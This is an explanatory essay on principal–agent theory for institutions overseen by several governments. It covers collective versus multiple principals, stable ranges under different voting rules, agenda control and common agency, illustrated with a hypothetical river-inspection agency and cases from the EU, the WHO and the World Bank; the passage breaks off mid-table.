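# Divided oversight and the autonomy of institutions with several principals

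## What are collective and multiple principals, and what counts as autonomy?

Oversight is divided when an institution answers to several overseers who want different things from it. Most international organisations have divided oversight, since many member states share one governing board, and so do national regulators that answer to both a president and a legislature. Economists and political scientists study such arrangements with principal–agent theory. A *principal*, or overseer, is an actor that grants authority to another and can change or withdraw the grant. An *agent* is the institution or official that acts on that authority. The textbook case has one principal and one agent, such as an employer and an employee. When there are several principals, their disagreement may weaken their control and let the agent enlarge its own role, but it may also prevent the agent from acting or leave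 it under the control of the strongest principal.

### Why governments delegate, and how they keep hold

Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. An actor must be able to both grant and revoke authority to count as a principal. The US Congress can impeach a president, but that alone does not make it his principal, because Congress did not give him his office. If Congress authorises him to design environmental regulations and keeps the right to withdraw that authority, it is his principal for that task. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, calls a grant that nobody can revoke an abdication. In his example, a plumber who mends your pipes is your agent only if you gave permission, and is otherwise a Good Samaritan or a vandal.

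Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, collect the usual reasons why governments delegate to an institution instead of bargaining directly with one another. A standing secretariat can gather information that states would not share with each other. It makes their promises more credible and bargaining easier. It can also stop each new majority on a board from undoing the work of the last by fixing the order of votes. And because no treaty foresees everything, someone has to fill in the details later. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, drew on the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes.

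The drawback of delegation is that the people who do the work acquire knowledge and aims of their own. An inspector sees things on the ground that a minister learns about only if she reports them. She may also care about her career, her office's budget or the cause it serves more than any member government does. Principals therefore attach controls when they delegate authority. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, list four, which they examined in two decades of reform and lending at the World Bank: selection of staff, monitoring, procedural checks and the terms of the contract. Governments choose the director, demand reports, prescribe steps that must come before a decision, and hold back money or dismiss people when they dislike the result. These controls take resources even when the agent is loyal, so Hawkins and colleagues count the expense of supervision,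 along with the agent's misdeeds, among the losses from delegation.

### One agency, two forms

Suppose five states share a river and set up an agency to check what factories discharge into it. The agency has fifty inspectors and costs 50 million euros a year. The states can arrange their oversight in two ways.

Five states can sign one treaty, create a board on which each state has one vote, and let any three states set the budget and instruct the director. The five states are then a *collective principal*, meaning several actors who must reach a joint decision, under some voting rule, before they can instruct or sanction the agent. A government that dislikes the director's work can complain to her, but it cannot cut her budget unless two other states agree.

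Each state can instead sign its own grant of 10 million euros, with its own conditions and reporting dates. The states are then *multiple principals*, meaning that each has a separate contract with the same agent, or a separate means of influencing it. A dissatisfied government can stop its payment without the others' support, which cuts the agency's income by a fifth.

Tierney takes this distinction from Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, who studied parties in the US Congress. *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) extended it to research on development aid. The main consequence is that if the members of a collective principal cannot agree on a new director, contract or instruction, the status quo stands, whereas any one of multiple principals can change its own contract without the others' agreement.

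The term "collective principal" covers a wide range of bodies because voting rules differ. Tierney gives three examples. NATO's council needs unanimity to change a commander's orders, while the World Health Organization's assembly needs only a simple majority of states. The World Bank's board weights votes by shares, and as few as eight of 181 countries could at that time form a majority. Members of one board may also differ in power. Changes to the founding articles of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) require 85 per cent of the votes, and when Tierney wrote, only the United States held enough to block them alone.

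Hooghe and Marks distinguish delegation, which is how much authority states give to an independent body, from pooling, which is how far states let themselves be outvoted by one another. Across 72 international organisations in 2010, the two were almost entirely uncorrelated (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization votes by simple majority and gives its secretariat little to do beyond servicing committees. In the Andean Community, a bloc of South American states, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, while each member keeps a veto over final decisions. In theory, a board should find it hardest to rein in its staff under the Andean combination, since the staff have much to do and any member can block a correction. This combination may not be rare, since Hooghe and Marks also found that the broader an organisation's range of policies, the more its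 members delegate and the less willing they are to give up the veto.

Institutions often combine the two forms. The European Commission has multiple principals because it answers to both the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, but each of those is itself a collective principal that must vote before it can act. Many United Nations agencies have a governing body in which states decide together, but they also receive earmarked money, which donors give for purposes they specify. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, examined how states fund these organisations to challenge the usual view that they are governed multilaterally. In her later Columbia SIPA essay, *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, she states that the governing bodies do not directly control the earmarked money.

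It is therefore safer to classify each lever than the whole institution. Tierney treats Congress and the president as multiple principals of any American agency, because either can monitor, reward or punish it without the other's consent. That is right for a hearing or a dismissal. But a new statute normally needs both chambers and the president's signature, so for that lever the two behave much more like a collective principal. Similarly, if the five river states had voted on the basic budget and also made private grants for favourite projects, they would have been a collective principal for the budget and multiple principals for the grants.

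Writers use the term *common agency* inconsistently. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) introduced it to economists in *Common Agency* for one agent whom several principals try to influence simultaneously and independently, such as a firm taxed by several levels of government. They exclude groups that decide together, such as shareholders who disagree about a company's aims but set the manager's pay by a collective procedure, because such a group can be treated as a single principal. Tierney uses the term for both collective and multiple principals. Hawkins and colleagues reject the economists' concept as too broad because it counts anyone who can alter an agent's incentives as a principal, which would make a civil servant the agent of newspapers and lobby groups. The term is least confusing when it means only multiple principals, and readers of articles on international organisations should check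 which form the author means.

Whether principals are collective or multiple affects how much weight one member's complaint carries. Tierney criticises a formal model by the political scientist Leslie Johns for treating members of the UN Security Council as separate principals of the weapons inspectors in Iraq. If they were, a French or Russian complaint would carry the threat of a changed contract. If the Council is a collective principal, the complaint is only an opinion until the Council acts on it.

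### Discretion, autonomy and slack

When people call an institution "independent", they may mean that it has discretion, autonomy or agency slack. *Discretion* is the room that principals deliberately grant an agent in its contract. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him; he would have less discretion if she had ordered a frontal assault at noon. *Autonomy* is the range of action an agent can take without being stopped or reversed, whether or not anyone granted it, so it depends on the balance of power among the parties. *Agency slack* is action by the agent that its principals do not want.

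Discretion, autonomy and slack do not always go together. If the river states tell their director to "protect the water by whatever inspections you think fit" but then read every report and control every appointment, she has wide discretion and little autonomy. She has little discretion but wide autonomy if they write her a forty-page rulebook and never open her reports. She may also have great autonomy and no slack, because she happens to want what they want.

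Specialists have applied these terms differently to the same case. Hawkins and colleagues, Tierney among them, wrote that the Iraq inspectors had substantial discretion over where to look but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Two years later, Tierney argued that the US government could do very little to shape what the inspectors did or reported. Pressure is easy to document, but it shows that the inspectors lacked autonomy only if it changed what they did or reported.

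Slack has two forms. *Shirking* is doing less work than the principals want. *Slippage* is shifting policy away from what the principals want and towards the agent's own preference. If the board orders 100 factory inspections and the director carries out 60, she has shirked. If she carries out all 100 but also starts sampling the run-off from farms, which the board never wanted, that is slippage. Only slippage can produce *mandate expansion*, the growth of an institution's tasks, powers or subjects beyond its original assignment. Writers use these terms loosely too. Hooghe and Marks, for example, write "shirking" for an agent that pursues its own agenda, which is slippage under the stricter definition. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, 2022) describes "agency slack" as the common label for international bureaucracies that, in the view of member states,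 acted against their intentions and overstepped their mandates.

To judge whether an agent is slacking, we take a collective principal to want what it has decided under its own rules. Tierney borrows an example from the political scientist David Lake, a liberal in a heavily Republican congressional district. Lake is unhappy with how his representative votes, but the representative is not shirking when he follows the majority of Lake's neighbours. Similarly, if three of the five river states vote for farm sampling, the two outvoted states may have a grievance, but carrying out the vote is not slack. Multiple principals make no joint decision against which to judge the agent, so the same farm samples can breach one state's grant and be exactly what another state paid for.

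### What division can do

The central claim in this literature is that when principals are divided, they lose control and the agent gains room to act. The river agency is a simple example of this reasoning, and it also shows that a small change in the circumstances can make the reasoning fail.

The treaty requires the director to monitor "pollution of the river", and she decides on her own that this includes farms. States A and B are pleased, C and D object, and E does not care and abstains. The board needs three votes to do anything, and C and D have only two, so the sampling continues. The director has enlarged her agency's work against the wishes of two members, without needing permission from the others. This outcome depends on the *default*, meaning what happens if the principals make no decision. In this version, the default is that the agent's act stands.

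Now suppose the treaty requires the board to approve every new line of work in the annual budget. The five states hold the same views as before. This time A and B fall a vote short, and farm sampling never begins. If the quarrel spreads to the whole budget, and no budget can pass without the board's consent, the agency may be unable to pay even its factory inspectors. Here the same disagreement produces the rival outcome, *paralysis*.

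Disagreement among states can also prevent them from creating an agent in the first place. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less as *preference heterogeneity*, the distance between their preferences, grows. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which states delegate only if their aims are sufficiently aligned and they face little uncertainty about each other's preferences. Koremenos, however, found that delegation to outside bodies becomes more common as the parties to an agreement become more numerous and more different. These findings may be compatible, because she examined agreements that states had already concluded, and parties that distrust one another have good reason to want an outside judge once they reach an agreement. The institutions available for study are therefore a biased sample,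 since the most divided groups of states may never have created one. The interesting cases are often those in which the founders agreed at the start and fell out later.

A third possibility is *capture* by one principal. Suppose A runs the only laboratory and pays the salaries of thirty of the fifty inspectors. The board is deadlocked, so it cannot give the director orders that would offset A's influence, and she starts consulting A's ministry before she plans the year. To outsiders, the agency appears to have escaped its board, and in a sense it has, but it now answers to A alone. Critics accuse the same institutions of being out of control and of being captured. Hawkins and colleagues begin with some protesters who see the World Bank and the IMF as runaway bureaucracies and others who see them as instruments of the powerful.

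The principals can also exchange votes. E is indifferent to farms but badly wants a new laboratory on its own territory. C and D promise to vote for the laboratory, E votes with them on farms in return, and the board ends the sampling by three to two, although no principal has changed its opinion about farms. Such *vote trading* depends on *preference intensity*, how much each principal cares about the matter at hand, so a researcher who has measured only how far apart the states' positions are will not predict it.

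These possibilities concern a board that votes. If C and D hold separate grants, they can withdraw 20 of the agency's 50 million euros in the same week, and the director has to ask whether A and B will make up the difference. But principals with separate powers may not use them. The political scientist Gailmard modelled several legislative principals who can each pay to audit an agency, where one principal's audit informs them all. At some audit costs, each leaves the job to the others, and the group does less oversight than its members would jointly prefer. They lose control even though they all want the same thing from the agency. This complicates any test of the central claim, because an agency with more overseers may have more autonomy for reasons unrelated to disagreement among them.

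### Who ordered the expansion?

When an institution's mandate grows while its overseers are quarrelling, the principals have often asked for the growth, so the quarrel may not be the cause. For example, three of the five river states may have voted for farm sampling over loud protests from the other two. In that case the director was following instructions, even though the record is full of conflict.

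The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq show how hard it can be to distinguish discretion from autonomy. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a body of inspectors, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. A winning coalition in the Council gave UNSCOM discretion to choose additional sites for inspection. In 1995 UNSCOM set up a unit to uncover what Iraq was hiding, relying on its own reading of its mandate and despite Russian opposition. The Council could not agree to reverse the decision, so the unit stayed. This looks like an expansion initiated by the agent. Yet Tierney describes the inspectors as faithful to instructions from an earlier, united Council. On that view, they were still serving their principal after some of its members had changed their minds.

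The dates of documents and who drafted them help show whether an institution's growth was ordered or autonomous. If member states wrote a resolution or budget line before the new activity began, they ordered the growth. If the activity came first, and the board approved it a year later or never discussed it, the agent took the initiative, though the principals may have been content. A failed objection is better evidence of autonomy, because some principals tried to stop the activity but could not assemble the votes, and the agent carried on. Even then, one has to check that no powerful member was quietly behind the activity, since capture would produce much the same evidence.

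Autonomy is hardest to judge when control leaves no record. Imagine that the river agency's director would like to visit 200 farms a year but knows that three states would vote to stop her if she went above 80. She visits 80, and no one complains or votes. Now imagine a different director who thinks 80 visits are plenty, and a board that never reads her reports. The two agencies would have identical records, even though the first director is tightly controlled and the second could do as she pleased. Social scientists call this *observational equivalence*, meaning that two explanations predict the same visible facts. The absence of sanctions therefore can't show whether an agency is autonomous, because principals whose threats work never need to carry them out.

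A researcher can tell the two directors apart if the principals' wishes change and the agency learns of the change without receiving an order. Suppose an election in one state raises the board's tolerance from 80 farms to 120. The director who had been watching the board goes up to 120, and the one who had been left alone stays at 80. The researcher also needs an independent record of what each director wanted, such as internal plans, early drafts or proposals she withdrew before the board saw them, and has to rule out a private instruction from a minister. Such evidence is scarce. Tierney concedes in a footnote that, because of observational equivalence, a few positive results reveal little, and he hopes for a large number of studies that point the same way.

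## Why can a divided board fail to reverse what its agent has done?

The river agency's director kept sampling farms because the two states that objected could not find a third vote. Political scientists generalise from cases like hers with a *spatial model* of voting, which places policies on a line and assumes that each state prefers the policies closest to its own favourite. This model underlies the claim that division weakens control, which Kleine calls the conventional wisdom in *Trading Control*. It also shows how much control depends on the voting rule as well as on the default.

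### Five states on a line

Suppose the states disagree about how strictly the agency should inspect, on a scale from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (every site, every week). Their favourite policies, called *ideal points*, are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the director's is 100. We name each state after its ideal point. A state judges a policy only by its distance from that point, so state 30 likes 20 and 40 equally and prefers both to 50.

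The director moves first and sets a level of inspection. The board can then replace it with any other level, provided that enough states vote for the same replacement. If they don't, her level stands. Assume for now that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point, that voting costs nothing, and that the director would rather stop short than have the board overrule her. She will then pick the highest level that the board lacks the votes to change.

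If three of the five votes are enough, that level is 50. If she chose 60, or any other level above 50, states 10, 30 and 50 would all prefer to go back to 50 and would have the votes to do it. At 50, only states 10 and 30 want less inspection and only states 70 and 90 want more, so neither side has a majority.

If the board needs four votes, the agent is safe at 60, because states 70 and 90 will not vote to lower it. She can go as high as 70, but at 71 state 70 becomes the fourth vote for a cut. Under unanimity she can go as high as 90, because all five states want a cut only above that point.

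The policies that the principals lack the votes to change form the *stable range*, which formal theorists call the core. Here it is the single point 50 under simple majority, 30 to 70 when the board needs four votes, and 10 to 90 under unanimity. More generally, suppose policies lie on a line, *n* states are ordered by their ideal points, and a change needs *q* votes, where *q* is more than half of *n*. The stable range runs from the ideal point of state number *n* − *q* + 1 to that of state number *q*. With five states and four votes, it runs from the second state to the fourth.

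If the states are closer together, at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the director's best result stays at 50 when three votes are needed to correct her, but falls to 55 with four and 60 under unanimity. The wider disagreement therefore gains her 15 points under the four-vote rule and 30 under unanimity, but nothing under simple majority. When positions lie on a single line, division among the principals helps the agent only if the board needs more than a bare majority to correct her.

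The reasoning goes back to studies of American government, among them *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989). Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, applied it to the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on European law, and to two of its agents, the European Commission and the Court of Justice. They rank seven governments from least to most enthusiastic about integration and assume that both agents are more enthusiastic than any of them. Under unanimity, the agents can push policy almost to government 7's position. The Council's qualified majority, which required roughly five-sevenths of the weighted votes, limits them to government 5's position, and a simple majority would limit them to government 4's. Tsebelis and Garrett think this helps explain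 why bureaucracies and courts are relatively weak in countries where one chamber governs by simple majority.

The spatial model involves no deception. The states know exactly what the director wants and what she has done, but they still cannot reverse it. Tsebelis and Garrett criticise earlier scholars who held that the Commission and the Court advanced integration while pretending to be technically and legally neutral. That account requires governments to miss what academics can plainly see, although governments have more reason to look.

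*Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community* (Pollack 1997) addresses the dispute over whether member states still dominated the Community or had lost control of the Commission and the Court. Pollack's answer, restated in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack 1999), is that sanctions generally require a positive decision by the principals, so an agent can drift as long as it does not provoke the majority needed to punish it. The Council could overturn some Commission decisions by qualified majority, and sometimes did. But cutting back the Commission's mandate in the treaty required every government to agree and every country to ratify the change. Pollack calls treaty revision the "nuclear option", very effective but hard to use. The same agent can therefore have a narrow stable range for its daily decisions and a very wide one for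 its basic powers.

### What the width of the range depends on

The total amount of disagreement on a board is a poor guide to how much freedom its agent has. Under the four-vote rule, state 10 could move to 0 and state 90 to 100, and the stable range would still be 30 to 70. Only the second and fourth states matter, because their votes decide whether a correction passes. If those two moved to 45 and 55, the outermost states would be as far apart as before, but the director would lose 15 points of room at either end.

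The number of overseers can also mislead, because a new veto widens the range only if its holder's position lies outside that range. If the river states admitted a sixth member at 60 and kept the unanimity rule, the range would still run from 10 to 90. A new member at 100 would widen it by 10 points. This qualifies the argument in Tsebelis's *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change when a political system has more actors who must consent, or when their positions are further apart, and that bureaucrats and judges become more independent as a result.

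The same logic applies when overseers sit in different institutions but must all consent to a change. Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996) analyzes presidential power, congressional dominance and bureaucratic autonomy in a single model. The president and the two chambers are in effect a small board that needs something close to unanimity to reverse an agency's action by statute.

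The stable range measures the director's autonomy, even if she doesn't use all of it. A director who wanted 60 would choose 60 under both the four-vote rule and unanimity, even though she could go further without being reversed.

An agent who misjudges the edge of the range can lose a lot. Suppose the director sets inspections at 100 under the four-vote rule. States 10, 30, 50 and 70 all want a cut, and state 70 will accept any replacement less than 30 points from its ideal. If state 30 writes the motion, it can propose 41 and win. If the director had set inspections at 70, she would have kept that level. In practice she doesn't know the states' ideal points exactly, so she has a reason to stay some way inside the range.

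The director has more freedom when correcting her takes time and money. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that governments can monitor their agents and pass new laws at little expense, but they acknowledge that calling a conference to revise a treaty takes time and money. Suppose a special session of the river board takes time and money that each state values at 5 points of policy. Under simple majority the director can now set inspections at 55, because state 50 would gain only 5 points from a correction and lose 5 by holding the session. This is true whether the other states are far apart or close together. An agent can therefore have some autonomy even when its principals agree, and it has more when overseers leave the monitoring to one another, as in Gailmard's model.

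### When the agent needs permission first

So far the director's act has stood unless the board replaced it. Now suppose she needs prior approval from four of the five states to change the level of inspection, which is currently 50. Only states 70 and 90 would like more inspection, so she cannot raise the level at all.

A lower starting point gives her an opening. Suppose inspections stand at 20, and she can put one proposal to the board, which must take it or leave it. State 10 will refuse any increase, so she needs the other four. State 30 is the hardest of them to satisfy. It is 10 points from the current policy and will accept anything no more than 10 points away on the other side, which means that she can ask for 40. (At exactly 40 state 30 is indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent voter says yes.)

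The table shows the levels of inspection that a director who wants 100 can secure under each of the two defaults. "Far apart" means states at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and "close" means states at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60.

| Votes needed | Acts first, states far apart | Acts first, states close | Needs approval, starts at 20, states far apart | Needs approval, starts at 20, states close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
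| Three of five | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Four of five | 70 | 55 | 40 | 70 |
| All five | 90 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

A stricter voting rule helps the agent when she can act first, because her opponents have to win over another state for each extra vote, but it hinders her when she needs approval, because she then has to find the extra votes herself. The effect of disagreement also depends on whether she can act first. Under the four-vote rule, moving the states apart takes her from 55 to 70 if she acts first and from 70 down to 40 if she must ask. Anyone who claims that divided principals free their agent, or that they paralyse it, is therefore assuming, without saying so, either that the agent can act first or that it needs approval.

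Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, argue that international staff's ability to change their own organisation depends on whether they may act without prior approval and how widely the rules spread voting power among states. They expect unilateral expansion where staff can act first and many states must agree to stop them, but none where many states must agree and the staff need permission. Where fewer states hold the voting power, they can readily stop an unwanted act, but the staff also have fewer governments to persuade, so they gain influence through their proposals.

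Both defaults exist inside the World Health Organization. Its director-general drafts the budget, but the assembly of member states must pass it by two-thirds of those present and voting. The reports of its expert committees need only the director-general's approval for publication, and Cortell and Peterson note that no coalition of states can alter them. Member states therefore have more control over the staff's budget than over its expert advice. In 1981 the assembly adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes that WHO and UNICEF staff had promoted for years, over the opposition of the Reagan administration. The staff needed a majority, so the United States could not block the code alone. Cortell and Peterson present such cases as illustrations of their argument and concede that they cannot isolate the effect of each rule.

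The European Union has given its oversight committees different defaults, under a system known as comitology. Tsebelis and Garrett described in 2001 how representatives of the member governments reviewed the Commission's implementation of some laws. An advisory committee could object by simple majority but had no veto. A management committee sent a decision to the Council if a qualified majority disapproved of it, whereas a regulatory committee sent it unless a qualified majority approved. If the committee was evenly split, the Commission's decision therefore stood under the management procedure but went to the Council under the regulatory one. The Council then needed a qualified majority to overturn it. Of the legislation passed between 1987 and 1995, 80 per cent had no such committee, and about 40 per cent of the rest had only an advisory one. For nearly nine-tenths of these laws, governments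 that disliked the Commission's implementation had no effective remedy except to pass another law.

A veto can protect an agent's acts from being reversed and also leave the agent with little to do. From 1958 to 1987, a period Tsebelis and Garrett name after the "Luxembourg compromise", national governments could veto legislation in the Council. In principle this gave the Commission wide discretion in carrying out European law, since any sympathetic government could block a correction. But the Council passed few laws, so the Commission had little to carry out. After 1987, qualified majority voting narrowed its discretion over each law, while a surge of single-market legislation gave it many more occasions to use that discretion. Tsebelis and Garrett consider the Commission the main driver of integration in the decade that followed. Other scholars had already described this history, so its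 fit with their model is only modest evidence for the model. Still, the history suggests that an agent's influence depends on how many tasks its principals give it as well as on how much discretion it has in each.

### The power to write the proposal

In the close group, the four-vote rule lets the director move policy from 20 to 70, although no state wants more than 60. The states accept 70 because they dislike the existing policy even more, and only she can propose an alternative. This power to decide which proposals the principals vote on is called *agenda control*. The states hardly disagree, so disagreement cannot explain the result.

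The value of the agent's right to propose depends on how easily the board can amend what she offers. In the earlier example where the states are far apart and inspections are at 20, if the board can amend her proposal freely, state 30 can refuse to vote for 40 and hold out for 30. The states that want more inspection will probably accept 30. Pollack therefore argues that an agent gains most from its right to propose when the principals can adopt its proposal more easily than they can amend it.

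The European Union adopted such an arrangement in the 1980s. Under its "cooperation procedure", only the Commission could propose a law, and the Council could pass the proposal by qualified majority but needed unanimity to change it. On the river board, an equivalent rule would require four votes to adopt 40 and five to amend it to 30. States 50, 70 and 90 would block the amendment, and 40 would pass. If adoption also required unanimity, the right to propose would give very little power, because State 10 would vote no and inspections would stay at 20.

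An agent that makes proposals still needs the decisive voters to accept them. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, model an organisation like the World Bank, whose staff recommend projects to a board with weighted votes. The United States held 15.6 per cent of the Bank's votes in late 2022. The model assumes that the staff want only to run more projects, that one powerful state cares only about its political gains, and that the other members care only about development. The staff end up serving both the powerful state and the other members. They recommend some weak projects because the powerful state will support them, and some very good ones that bring it no political gain.

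The balance depends on how much the staff know. If they are good at judging projects, the ordinary members trust their recommendations and vote for them, so the powerful state's large share of the vote matters less. If the staff are too good, that state may get so little from membership that it leaves. These results rest on deliberately stark assumptions about what each party wants, but they show that an agent can appear to favour an overseer whose aims it does not share and whose orders it does not take, simply because it needs enough votes to pass its proposals.

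### When two issues are on the table

In the model that places states' preferences on a single line, an agent overseen by simple majority must adopt the middle state's position. This may not hold when the board votes on two matters together.

In this example, a smaller board of three states, each with one vote, must decide how many farms and how many ports the agency visits each month. State A wants no visits, state B wants 60 farm visits and no port visits, and state C wants 60 port visits and no farm visits. The board must choose one of three packages, and each state prefers the package closest to its wishes in straight-line distance. The table gives these distances, rounded.

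| Package | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0 farms, 20 ports | 20 | 63 | 40 |
| Y: 40 farms, 0 ports | 40 | 20 | 72 |
| Z: 20 farms, 40 ports | 45 | 57 | 28 |

X beats Y with the votes of A and C, Y beats Z with the votes of A and B, and Z beats X with the votes of B and C. Each state's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. With these three ideal points, two states will always prefer some other package to the one chosen, so the stable range under simple majority is empty.

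Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. *The Political Economy of Law*, a survey by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast under their joint pen name McNollgast, traces the line from his work to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem and to later proofs that majority decisions are unstable unless some rule restricts the process. Some scholars infer that every collective decision is either accidental or determined by whoever controls the agenda. Others focus on the rules that restrict the process. Pollack (1995), in *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy?*, draws on Kenneth Shepsle's work on the US Congress for the idea that committees and voting procedures can produce a stable result by limiting which alternatives come to a vote.

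A cycle harms an agent that must live with whatever the board decides, because there is always a majority that would replace its latest act. But an agent that controls the agenda can exploit the cycle. Suppose the agency follows package X, and the director, who likes farm visits, wants Y. A direct vote fails, since A and C prefer X. So she first proposes Z, which passes with the votes of B and C. She then proposes Y against Z, wins with the votes of A and B, and closes the meeting. C's vote for Z has led to Y, the package C likes least. If C had expected the second vote, it would have opposed Z and kept X, so her plan works only on principals who consider each vote separately or do not know what she will propose next.

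Stricter voting rules restore stability. If the three states needed unanimity, X, Y and Z would all be safe, because any move away from one of them would make at least one state worse off. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, under standard assumptions about preferences, a board deciding two such matters always has at least one stable policy if it requires more than two-thirds of the votes. A four-of-five rule meets that condition. The argument that division gives the agent a protected range is therefore most secure for boards with demanding voting rules, where that range is also widest.

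Pollack notes that principals let a single agent make the proposals partly because the losing side could otherwise introduce new motions endlessly. The power they gave the agent to keep their own meetings in order then also gives it influence.

### Can the principals see it coming?

The spatial model starts with an agent that already has its powers. One objection is that principals who can work through these examples will do so before they delegate, and will grant less authority or attach tighter rules. Two studies of legislatures support this objection. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that the US Congress gives the executive less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. John Huber and Charles Shipan found in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) that legislatures write more detailed statutes when they have the capacity to do so and disagree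 with the executive that will carry out the laws.

Similarly, in Europe, the Commission wanted more regulatory capacity but recognised that the Council would not transfer further power to it, so it proposed specialised agencies instead. Kelemen writes in *The Politics of Eurocratic Structure* that the member states agreed but limited the agencies' authority and demanded that their own appointees control them.

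The river example illustrates the objection. Suppose that without a treaty there is no inspection, so policy stands at 0, and that all five states must sign. If they are at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the state at 10 will accept inspections only up to 20. A four-vote rule would let the director reach 70, and even a simple-majority rule would let her reach 50, so that state won't sign unless the treaty itself caps inspections at 20. If the founders are instead at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, they can all sign a loose treaty with a four-vote rule, because the director will go to 55, which they all prefer to 0.

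This kind of anticipation could mislead a researcher. If divided founders create weak agencies and united founders create strong ones, she could find less autonomy under divided boards even if the spatial model is correct.

Tsebelis and Garrett reply that principals also have to agree on restrictions, which is harder under unanimity than under qualified majority. The voting rule that makes it difficult to reverse the agent therefore also makes it difficult to restrict it. They add that whether a given council overcomes its differences is an empirical matter. Their reply points to a gap in the evidence for the objection. The two studies of legislatures deal mainly with disagreement between lawmakers and the executive, which gives lawmakers a common reason to write tight rules. When lawmakers disagree among themselves, they also differ over what the rules should say.

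The second part concerns principals who respond by passing no law. Often they can't, because a law already exists and the agent is applying it. Tsebelis and Garrett also consider this response extreme, because laws usually outlast the officials who first carry them out, and the next officials may want something different.

Even principals who agree on procedures may not get the control they expect. According to McNollgast, elected officials design the procedures of government to steer later decisions by agencies, courts and their own successors. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined one such procedure, the requirement that an agency publish a draft rule and take comments, during a reform of how Medicare pays doctors. If the requirement had secured political control, the agency should have responded most to the doctors whom the reform was meant to benefit,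 but it responded more to those who expected their fees to fall. This is a single case, and its author cautions that Congress may still have had influence by other routes.

Foresight helps least when the principals' preferences diverge after they have delegated. The founders who signed the loose treaty stood between 40 and 60. Suppose that ten years later, elections have moved them to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the director raises inspections from 55 to 70. States 10, 30 and 50 now want to impose a cap or require prior approval, but they are one vote short, because state 70 has what it wants and state 90 would like more. If the new rule needs a treaty amendment, state 90 can block it alone. The founders' calculations were correct for the preferences they held when they signed.

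Late repairs sometimes succeed. In 1970 the US Congress left the new Environmental Protection Agency with flexible procedures for making rules on air pollution. As McCubbins and colleagues recount, Congress replaced them in 1977 with more demanding ones, which required a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the agency's reasons. Enough members supported the change to reduce the discretion that the earlier Congress had left. Tsebelis and Garrett point out that European governments also corrected errors of detail in their treaties at later conferences.

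The 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam illustrates both sides of the argument. Pollack finds that governments attached elaborate controls to the new powers they gave the Commission, the Court and the European Parliament, as the objection predicts. He also expected governments to try to use treaty conferences to punish agents that had gone too far, but usually to fail because one dissenting government is enough to protect the agent. A government whose consent is necessary for a new grant of power can demand conditions before it signs, but once the power exists, the governments that want to limit it need everyone else's consent.

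Some principals foresee all this and choose to protect the agent anyway. Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, argues that a group in power knows it may lose office, and that its opponents could then turn the agency against its original purpose. The group therefore makes the agency hard for later politicians to control, even if the agency works less well as a result. The opponents, if they have a say in the design, demand ways to intervene. In the river treaty, a founder who feared a future majority of lax states might insist on unanimity for any cut in inspections, knowing that this would leave the director free to go further than the founder would like.

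## What changes when each overseer can reward or punish the agent on its own?

If each river state pays the agency through its own grant, the stable range no longer protects the director, because the states that dislike farm sampling can pressure her without a third vote. State C can immediately offer her more money to leave the farms alone, and state D can withhold money if she samples them. But states A and B, which like the sampling, can raise their payments for it just as quickly.

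Economists analyse this contest with models of common agency, in the narrow sense of one agent with several principals. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals cannot watch the agent at work, but they all see the result, and each promises a payment that depends on it. The agent adds up the offers and picks the action that suits her best given the total, regardless of which principal pays.

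Only some agents can turn a principal away. Bernheim and Whinston call common agency *delegated* when several parties choose the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker. They call it *intrinsic* when the agent already has the power to make a decision that affects others, who then try to influence it. A factory taxed by two levels of government is in this position, since it cannot drop one of them and stay in business. The river director, by contrast, could return a grant whose conditions she found intolerable.

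### The agent responds to the total

Suppose state A pays the agency 1,000 euros for every farm visit, and state C cuts its own grant by the same amount for each one. The two offers cancel, so the director earns nothing extra by visiting a farm or by staying away, and she does as she likes. A spends 1,000 euros on each visit and C saves that amount, so A's money in effect goes to C through the agency.

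These hidden payments between principals are central to Bernheim and Whinston's analysis. A principal can design its offer to cancel the others' offers and replace them with the combined offer it wants the agent to face. The offers are stable only when no principal wants a different combined offer. Principals can reach this point if each passes an equal share of its gain or loss to every other principal by adjusting what it pays the agent. The table shows this calculation for the five river states, in millions of euros a year.

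| State | Value of farm sampling to the state | Change in its grant if sampling goes ahead | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | +3.6 | +0.4 |
| B | +2.5 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
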